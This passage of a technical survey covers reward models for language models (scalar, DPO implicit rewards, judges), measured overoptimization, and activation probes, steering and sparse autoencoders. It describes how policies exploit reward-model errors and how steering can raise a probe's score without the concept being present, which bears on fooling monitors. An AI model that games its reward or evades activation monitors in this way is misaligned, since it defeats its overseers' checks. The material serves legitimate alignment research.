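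In *Diffusion Reward*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found another weakness in VIPER: its rewards dropped sharply on expert videos of unfamiliar tasks, even though the behaviour was just as good. They replaced the likelihood with a reward based on how much a video diffusion model's predictions vary. The model generates several possible next frames from the recent ones, and the agent receives a higher reward when these are alike, which usually happens when it is behaving like an expert. Combined with an exploration bonus and a reward for completing the task, this method beat the best alternative by 38% on seven gripper tasks and 35% on three robotic-hand tasks. However, an agent can also make the next frames predictable by avoiding anything uncertain, a risk that Escontrela and colleagues had already raised for video-prediction rewards.

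## Reward models for language models

To finish training a chatbot, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, known as the *policy*, so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. Like the searches for images, this training can exploit errors in the model that does the scoring.

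Researchers call many recent reward models generative, but they use the word for three different designs:

- A *judge* is a language model that reads a prompt and usually two answers, then writes which answer is better. Some judges write out their reasoning first.
- A *likelihood ratio* scores an answer by how much more probable it is under a trained language model than under a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning, relies on this score.
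- A true generative classifier learns p(answer | prompt, good) and p(answer | prompt, bad), and compares the two.

A judge is a discriminative classifier by the definitions used for images. It generates text, but that text is a label for its input, which is the prompt and the answers. A judge that writes out its reasoning is still discriminative, because it never has to model how probable the answers themselves are. Only the generative classifier performs analysis by synthesis. The likelihood ratio is the most similar method in common use.

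### Bradley-Terry training and implicit rewards

The standard design is a *scalar reward model*, a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt x and an answer a into a single number, r(x, a). Its training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If people preferred answer a⁺ to answer a⁻, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left[r(x,a^+)-r(x,a^-)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

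If the two scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the model gives the preferred answer an 82% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.20. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss, since it depends only on the difference between the scores.

The loss also barely constrains how much scores differ among good answers. If bad answers score 0, a good answer scoring 5 and another scoring 50 both have a loss close to zero. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), who train reward models for generated video in *SoliReward*, argue that this makes the reward model easier to exploit. They think a policy will learn to produce the few outputs with extreme scores, which may result from some irrelevant feature. To prevent this, they added pairs of good videos as ties, with a loss that is lowest when both score the same. Good videos then received more similar scores.

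DPO uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It starts from a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the policy for high scores but penalises it for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two. The best policy under this rule is

$$\pi(a|x) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(a|x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

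$$r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{ref}(a|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. The first term is the *implicit reward*. DPO puts it into the loss and trains the language model directly.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and the two answers have these log-probabilities:

| | Reference model | Trained model | Implicit reward |
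|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −40 | −42 | −0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −35 | −52 | −1.7 |

The difference in reward is 1.5, so the loss is again 0.20. But the preferred answer is now about 7.4 times less probable than under the reference model. This would not be an improvement for a generative classifier, because its model of good answers is trained to make them more probable.

If DPO's trained model perfectly matched the distribution of good answers and its reference model that of all answers, then by Bayes' rule the ratio of the probabilities they assign to answer a, given prompt x, would equal p(good | x, a) / p(good | x). DPO therefore has the form of a generative classifier but is trained with a discriminative objective, much like the CCA fine-tuning that raised a VAR's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

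### Why likelihood ratios depend on wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with scalar reward models. Both kinds started from the same six language models and used the same preference data and loss. The table shows how often each kind ranked a pair of answers correctly, averaged over the six models.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Implicit |
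|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit rewards were weakest when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how a training step changes each kind of model. Suppose people preferred "Yes" to "No". A training step raises a scalar model's score for "Yes" and for other answers that the language model represents similarly, which may include "Certainly". It raises the implicit reward for "Yes" only by making that word more probable. Since the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, "Certainly" may become less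 probable, and its reward would then fall.

They prove an extreme version of this for one-token answers and fixed representations, where training never changes how the implicit reward ranks two answers that were absent from the training data. Implicit rewards did even worse in a small experiment where models learned, from a few fixed phrasings, to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

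One rival explanation is that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good answers, which can be harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, although its language model could not produce any valid routes. So a likelihood ratio can classify answers well even when the model cannot generate correct ones.

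These results concern accuracy on fixed pairs. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards did better when chat-trained models had to judge mathematics and code. They also didn't test separate models of good and bad answers. Such models would also score an answer token by token, so they might also be sensitive to wording.

### Judges and unfamiliar data

A simple judge that can output only "A" or "B", with logits Z_A and Z_B, has the loss −log σ(Z_A − Z_B) when A is the better answer. This is the same Bradley-Terry loss used to train a scalar reward model. Unlike the scalar model, the judge processes both answers together and expresses its preference through words it has already learned.

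Even so, judges seem to generalise better. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on the same 400,000 preferences, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. They tested both on new examples from the same source and on two other benchmarks.

| | Same source | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Scalar, also trained to write answers | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
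| Plain judge | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The plain judge was slightly worse on familiar data but six points better on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge overfits less because its task is harder and more varied. They did not test that explanation separately.

GRAM is a judge with two additions. The first is a stage before training on preferences, in which it learns to write pairs of answers to each prompt. This gives it a model of p(answers | prompt). The stage is generative, but like the image term in a joint energy-based model, it doesn't use the labels. It helped most where labels were scarce. After training on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, GRAM ranked 71.6% of new pairs correctly, compared with 56.5% for a reward model without the first stage. Even with no summaries in the first stage, GRAM ranked 67.4% correctly.

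The other addition is label smoothing, which trains the judge to give the preferred answer a probability of 90% instead of 100%. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(Z_A-Z_B)+0.1\,(Z_A-Z_B)$$

Without the second term, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the logits grew, but the term makes the loss rise once the gap passes log 9, or about 2.2. This discourages extreme scores on the training pairs, but not necessarily on unfamiliar answers that a policy might find.

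Training a scalar reward model to also write answers improved all three of its scores at this size. The same change lowered all three scores in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, so adding generative training doesn't reliably help.

Reasoning before the verdict further improves accuracy. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a judge that can answer at once or reason first. It averaged 77.6% accuracy on three benchmarks when it answered at once and 84.2% when it reasoned. But a scalar model built on the same family of language models reached 83.2%. The scalar model had learned from 20 million annotations and the judge from 20,000 examples, so the judge's main advantage may be that it needs much less preference data. Wu and colleagues also found that published judges did better than published scalar models on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones, though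 these systems had learned from different data.

### From ranking answers to rewarding them

Reinforcement learning requires a number for each answer, but a judge produces a comparison. The usual solution is to compare each answer with a reference answer from the policy and use the probability that the judge prefers the new answer as the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RRC* that much of the judge's advantage is lost at this step. Their judges ranked answers far better than scalar models trained on the same preferences, but policies trained with the judges were only slightly better than those trained with the scalar models. The table shows how often a policy's answers beat reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which another language model picks the winner.

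| Reward used in training | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Scalar score | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Judge's probability | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Judge's ranking | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Judge's ranking, eight votes per pair | 37.8% | 40.0% |

On three of the study's other four benchmarks, the larger judge's probabilities produced a worse policy than the scalar scores did.

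The researchers blame the conversion into a number. A judge that has just written an argument for answer A is nearly certain to write "A", so its probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and no longer reflect how much better A is. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they used, can make this worse. It samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.990, 0.991 and 0.992 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, even if the tiny differences are noise.

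RRC has the judge compare the sampled answers with one another and rewards each answer in proportion to its number of wins, without using the probabilities. Among eight answers, the best gets seven wins and the worst none, however confident the judge is. This also caps the reward, which prevents the extreme scores that worried Lian and colleagues.

The experiment favours the judge in two ways. The judge learned from written human explanations as well as preferences, while the scalar model learned only from preferences. The main comparison also doesn't include a policy trained on scalar scores converted into ranks, so part of the gain may come from using ranks rather than from the judge itself.

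A judge's verdict can also depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first, so GRAM averages the results from both orders. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 has a version of its score that corrects for length. Judges can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and RRC breaks these cycles by dropping the preferences with the least support.

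### How researchers measure overoptimization

Measuring overoptimization requires a second, more trusted score. Asking people to rate answers throughout training would be slow and expensive, so in 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers and trained a *proxy* reward model on those labels. They then optimized a policy against the proxy and looked for the point where the proxy score kept rising but the gold score started to fall.

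They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. The simplest form of optimization is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is

$$K = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Keeping the best of 54 answers gives a K of about 3.0, and the best of 244 gives 4.5. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the 2022 results as showing that the gold score first rose in proportion to √K and later fell.

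Aouad and colleagues asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy. In a simplified model, they prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is similar to that for best-of-n sampling. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Past a certain K, more optimization is not guaranteed to bring any gain, and the policy can only exploit the proxy's errors.

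They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve proportional to √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. On such a curve, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter.

The bound holds however the proxy learns from the comparisons, so within this model a generative classifier could not exceed it either. But the model treats the quality of each answer as independent of all the others, so comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset. The theory therefore leaves out the possibility that generative training helps with unfamiliar inputs, as it is supposed to.

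The GRAM study used a similar test with best-of-n sampling. An oracle reward model, trained on separate preference data, scored the answers that each reward model selected. The oracle score fell once K passed about 3 with the other reward models, including the plain judge, but it fell less with GRAM. In reinforcement learning, the oracle score fell early with the other models but kept rising with GRAM. After that training, GPT-4 judged the policy's answers better than those of a baseline system 12.6% of the time with GRAM, 6.8% with the plain judge and 5.3% with the scalar model that had also learned to write answers. The rate before training was 4.6%.

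Unlike in the 2022 design, the proxy score in the best-of-n test came from another scalar model, not from the reward model that selected the answers. The results therefore show that GRAM's choices held up better under an outside evaluator, but they don't measure how far each reward model's own score drifted from the truth.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges of creative writing that give only a verdict with judges that also reason. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit votes on pairs of stories and agreed with 79% of the votes on new pairs. Smaller judges were then trained to reproduce its preferences.

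The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size. They nevertheless trained worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, judged by the highest gold rating that each policy reached. These ratings are Elo scores, which rank policies by wins and losses as in chess. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

| Judge | Highest gold rating of the policy |
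|---|---|
| Verdict only, trained | 961 |
| Reasoning, trained | 803 |
| Verdict only, untrained | 476 |

The rating of the policy trained by the reasoning judge later fell from 803 to 501. By then, a policy trained by an untrained reasoning judge was rated 542, although that judge agreed with the gold model on only 60.0% of the fixed pairs, against 83.2% for the trained one. Reasoning judges taken from partway through training could also produce better policies than the final, more accurate versions. Evidently, a judge's accuracy on human-written stories is a poor guide to how it will handle stories from a policy trained to score well with it.

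*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. Policies trained with small judges eventually received very high rewards from those judges, whether or not the judges reasoned. When a much larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the policies, those trained with non-reasoning judges fell to a very low score. Those trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak and declined less.

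The gold models used for evaluation may explain part of the disagreement. Raychev and colleagues' gold model gives a verdict without reasoning, while the other study's, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model, so in each study the winning judges resembled the gold model. A policy that exploits an error shared by its judge and the gold model would appear to be improving. Raychev and colleagues tried a different learned evaluator in a limited follow-up, with inconclusive results. The two studies also differ in their tasks and training methods, so the gold model is only one possible explanation.

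### Generative classifiers of text

The language models trained on CivilComments to predict a comment given its label were true generative classifiers. In 2025, Kasa and colleagues compared such classifiers with discriminative ones on nine datasets, including film reviews, news and offensive tweets. They trained every network from scratch, at three sizes and with seven amounts of data.

Kasa and colleagues found that, with few labelled examples, generative classifiers outperformed discriminative ones in twelve-layer networks but not in single-layer ones. With a single layer, every method performed close to chance when data were scarce, and only the discriminative network improved much with more data. A reward model usually starts from a large pretrained language model and has limited human data, which is closer to the conditions that favoured the generative approach, though the networks in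 the study weren't pretrained.

They also measured how much damage to the text each twelve-layer classifier could tolerate before its score fell by 10%.

| | Words removed | Words replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Generative, word by word | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The ordinary generative classifier was more fragile than the discriminative one. The diffusion model was the most robust, probably because it had learned to restore hidden words. As with sketches, training to repair damaged inputs may matter more for robustness than modelling the inputs. The diffusion model also fits the definition of a generative classifier less closely, since it labels a text by filling in a hidden label at the end. Random damage is a milder test than a policy that searches for the reward model's errors.

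None of these experiments trains a policy against p(answer | prompt, good). A fair comparison with Bradley-Terry training could start from one language model and one set of answers that people have marked good or bad. Pass-or-fail labels like those of Lian and colleagues would suit this better than preferences, because the winner of a pair may still be a bad answer. One copy of the language model would learn to write the good answers and another the bad ones. A scalar model would learn from pairs built from the same labels.

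The generative classifier would need testing with two rewards, since they should fail in different ways. The log-likelihood of an answer under the "good" model is a sum over its tokens, and each token lowers it, so a policy could raise this reward by writing short, predictable answers. The ratio of the two likelihoods can instead favor long answers. If each token is 5% more probable under the "good" model, 400 such tokens multiply the ratio by about 300 million, so a policy could raise its reward just by writing more of them.

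The study should compare the policies at equal values of K, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Human ratings would be the best gold score. If they aren't available, the study would need several learned evaluators that differ from the reward models in both form and training data.

The comparison also needs a baseline of answers sampled directly from the "good" model. If the aim were only to match the distribution of good answers, that model would already be the best available policy, and no search would be necessary. Optimization is worth its risks only if it produces better answers than these samples. If the likelihood resisted overoptimization while the ratio did not, the benefit would come from staying close to familiar answers, which the KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning also encourages.

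## Concept detectors that read a network's activations

A reward model scores text that a language model has already written. A concept detector can also work earlier, on the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. In a small model from Meta's Llama family, each list has 2,048 numbers. A detector for falsehoods or harmful requests takes such a list and returns a score.

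The simplest detector is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

Here h is the list of activations and b is a constant. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score rises as h moves along it. The probe classifies the concept as present when the score exceeds some threshold. This works well if the network represents the concept as a direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis.

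Both kinds of training can supply the weights. The usual discriminative method is logistic regression. The alternative is to average the activations of the examples that contain the concept (μ₊) and subtract the average of those that don't (μ₋). A generative classifier would use this *mean difference* if it modelled each class as a bell curve with the same variance s² in every direction:

$$\log\frac{p(h|\text{present})}{p(h|\text{absent})} = \frac{\|h-\mu_-\|^2-\|h-\mu_+\|^2}{2s^2} = \frac{(\mu_+-\mu_-)\cdot h}{s^2}+\text{constant}$$

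### Two directions for one concept

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings that applies equally well to activations. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (1.5, 0) when the concept is present and (−1.5, 0) when it is absent. In both cases, the first has a variance of 1.02, the second has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30.

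The mean difference is (3, 0), so it uses only the first activation. The second has the same average in both classes and carries no information about the concept by itself. But it does carry information about the noise in the first. When the second activation is 0.5 above its average, the first tends to be 1 below its own. Adding twice the second activation to the first cancels much of this noise, so the best direction is (1, 2). In matrix form, with Σ for the variances and covariances,

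$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-) = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix}0.15 & 0.30\\ 0.30 & 1.02\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

If both classes follow bell curves, this direction mislabels about 1% of examples and the mean difference about 7%.

With enough data, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which is generative, would both find (1, 2). *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that the two methods agree whenever the classes are bell curves with the same spread. The directions therefore differ because the simpler generative model ignores correlations, not because one objective is generative and the other discriminative.

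The mean difference is the less accurate detector here, but it describes how the activations change with the concept. The direction (1, 2) misrepresents that change because it gives its largest weight to an activation that the concept doesn't affect. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who took such weights as a map of a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

The difference also matters when researchers try to remove a concept. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Nora Belrose and others which implies that deleting the mean-difference direction prevents any linear probe from detecting the concept. In the example, that direction is the first activation. Deleting the direction (1, 2) instead would still let a new linear probe label about 90% of examples correctly.

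### Changing which statements a model treats as true

Marks and Tegmark trained both kinds of probe to separate true statements from false ones in three LLaMA-2 models. Each dataset contained statements of one simple form, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". To find where the model represents truth, they copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement and measured the effect on the model's answer. Based on the results, they used the activations at the end of the statement as the probes' input.

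In the two larger models, mean-difference probes transferred to other datasets about as accurately as logistic regression probes. When trained only on number comparisons, probes of either kind correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. In the smallest model, the mean-difference probes were less accurate.

The two directions differed more when Marks and Tegmark used them to change the activations. They showed the model a statement about Spanish vocabulary, added or subtracted a probe's direction, and had the model complete "This statement is:" with TRUE or FALSE. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for shifting the model's answers on false statements toward TRUE, and the second is for shifting its answers on true statements toward FALSE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model gave the wrong answer as confidently as it normally gives that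 same answer when it is correct.

| Probe's training data | Logistic regression, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
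| "Larger" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference had a far larger effect than logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, its effect was usually only slightly larger, and sometimes smaller.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the steps. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same score on that probe as the average true statement. For the mean difference, the step is the whole distance between the two averages. Any other direction reaches its target score with a shorter step. In the two-dimensional example, the mean-difference step has a length of 3 and the other step about 1.3.

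The last row of the table also gives reason to interpret these effects cautiously, because it shows that a direction can change a model's answers about truth without reliably detecting truth. Those probes learned to tell likely text from unlikely text, and on some of the datasets they labelled true and false statements worse than chance. Yet their mean difference changed the smaller model's answers considerably, perhaps because true statements about Spanish vocabulary are also the likely ones.

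### Detection and steering across 500 concepts

*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of detection and steering on a larger scale, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in two of Google's Gemma-2 models. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, another language model wrote examples that contained it. Each method learned the concept from 144 texts, half of which contained it. The test included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

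The detection score is the AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. For steering, a language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a very low rating on one lowers it sharply. Wu and colleagues chose the best step size for each method and concept, which removes the problem of unequal steps.

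| | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The two simple probes detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered better, as in the experiments on truth. Detection may have been fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The third row shows that a direction trained for both detection and steering can steer much better with almost no loss in detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked best for steering.

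### Steering as a search against the detector

Steering along a probe's direction is a mild form of optimization against that probe. It raises the probe's score more than a change of the same length in any other direction would, just as the simplest adversarial attack does. It is mild because the direction is fixed in advance, whereas a full search could adjust every activation separately and keep whatever scored well.

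In the two-dimensional example, adding (0.6, 1.2) to the average activations without the concept gives (−0.9, 1.2). The best classifier gives this point the same score as the average with the concept, (1.5, 0), but the second activation is 3.1 standard deviations from its average, which is the same in both classes. Doubling the step gives a score three times that of a typical positive example and puts the second activation 6.2 standard deviations from its average. Adding the mean difference instead gives exactly (1.5, 0), although going much further in that direction would also leave the region where real activations lie.

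*AxBench* shows a similar pattern in real models. With every method, larger steps made the text follow its instructions less well. At the earlier layers, the rating for the concept also rose and then fell as the steps grew. A linear probe's score, however, keeps rising with every step in its direction. More generally, a detector can stop indicating whether a concept is present when developers use it as a training target.

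### Features learned by reconstruction

Probes need labelled examples of each concept. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns thousands of features at once without labels, by compressing activations into a few active features and rebuilding them. Its encoder turns the activations h into a long list of features z, most of them zero, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ. Training minimises

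$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_0$$

where the last term counts the active features and λ sets the penalty for each. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the encoder as discriminative and the decoder as generative. But an SAE isn't a generative classifier, because it models neither labels nor probabilities.

Many researchers hoped that the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would match the concepts a model uses, so that a probe built from a few of them would ignore spurious features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks. Each SAE probe applied logistic regression to the features that differed most between the two classes, up to 128 of them. The comparison methods used the model's original activations.

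The SAE probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. They gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts, so it responded more to the English words than to the idea of a living room.

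At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test with harmful requests. Their unfamiliar data came from different sources, disguised the requests in new ways, and included harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as repeating it in capital letters. A linear probe on the original activations scored about 0.999. Probes using around 20 SAE features fitted the training data but transferred less well, and single features usually did worse still.

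The SAE's reconstruction lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. Training an SAE to reconstruct activations favors features that explain more of them, and harmful intent may explain very little. Generative image models have a similar problem when the label contributes little to the likelihood.

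SAEs may have helped the linear probe in this comparison. Smith and colleagues inspected SAE features and found that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed this and other misleading cues before training the final probes. Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, argued in a comment that even a perfect SAE might not make such probes transfer better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and that could be false however good the features are.

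Steering depends heavily on which features are chosen. In *AxBench*, SAE features scored 0.695 on detection and 0.165 on steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the features, detection rose to 0.917 but steering fell slightly, to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen also required that a feature affect the model's output, and set the step size separately for each one. Their features steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting. They tested only the most promising pairs of features and labels, so the result doesn't apply to SAE features in general.

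### Diffusion models of activations

More recent work models the distribution of activations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion activation lists from Llama models processing web text. The diffusion models learn without labels and treat each token separately.

Luo and colleagues used diffusion models to repair steered activations. After adding a steering direction, they mix the activations with an equal share of random noise and remove the noise in 20 steps. This moves the activations back towards values that the language model normally produces while keeping most of the intended change. In one example, a model steered with an SAE kept repeating "the determination of the method", and the repaired version gave a readable answer. In tests with SAE features, personality traits and positive sentiment,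 the repaired text was more fluent at the same concept strength, as judged by a language model. Larger diffusion models with more training worked better.

The diffusion models' internal units also worked well as detectors. On the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, Luo and colleagues found the best single unit for each task and measured its average AUROC:

| Source of the single unit | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
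|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| The language model's own neurons | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.87 |

This suggests that modelling activations can separate concepts better than an SAE's sparse reconstruction does. But the diffusion models are much larger than the SAEs. For the smaller Llama, they have up to 3.3 billion parameters, while the SAE has 0.1 billion. The comparison also uses single units, so it doesn't show that the diffusion models beat a probe that uses all the activations.

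A density over activations could also provide a check that a linear probe lacks. In the two-dimensional example, the best classifier can't distinguish the steered point (−0.9, 1.2) from a typical positive example. A bell curve fitted to the positive examples has a density about 120 times lower at that point than at their mean, and only about 0.8% of real positive examples would have a density that low. A monitor could therefore treat the probe's score as unreliable whenever the density is low, including for activations unlike any in the probe's training data.

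Luo and colleagues suggest using a high denoising error to flag unusual activations, but they have not tested this. The check could fail because generative image models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. The probe can also make mistakes on ordinary activations, which the check wouldn't catch.

These diffusion models describe activations in general, so they can't identify which concept is present without an added probe. *UniSteer* (2026) instead trains a flow-matching model that takes both activations and a text description as input. It applies the method of diffusion classifiers to activations, which makes it a full generative classifier. Comparing it with logistic regression on the same labelled activations, and then on steered ones, would test whether its scores are harder to raise than logistic regression's when the concept is absent.
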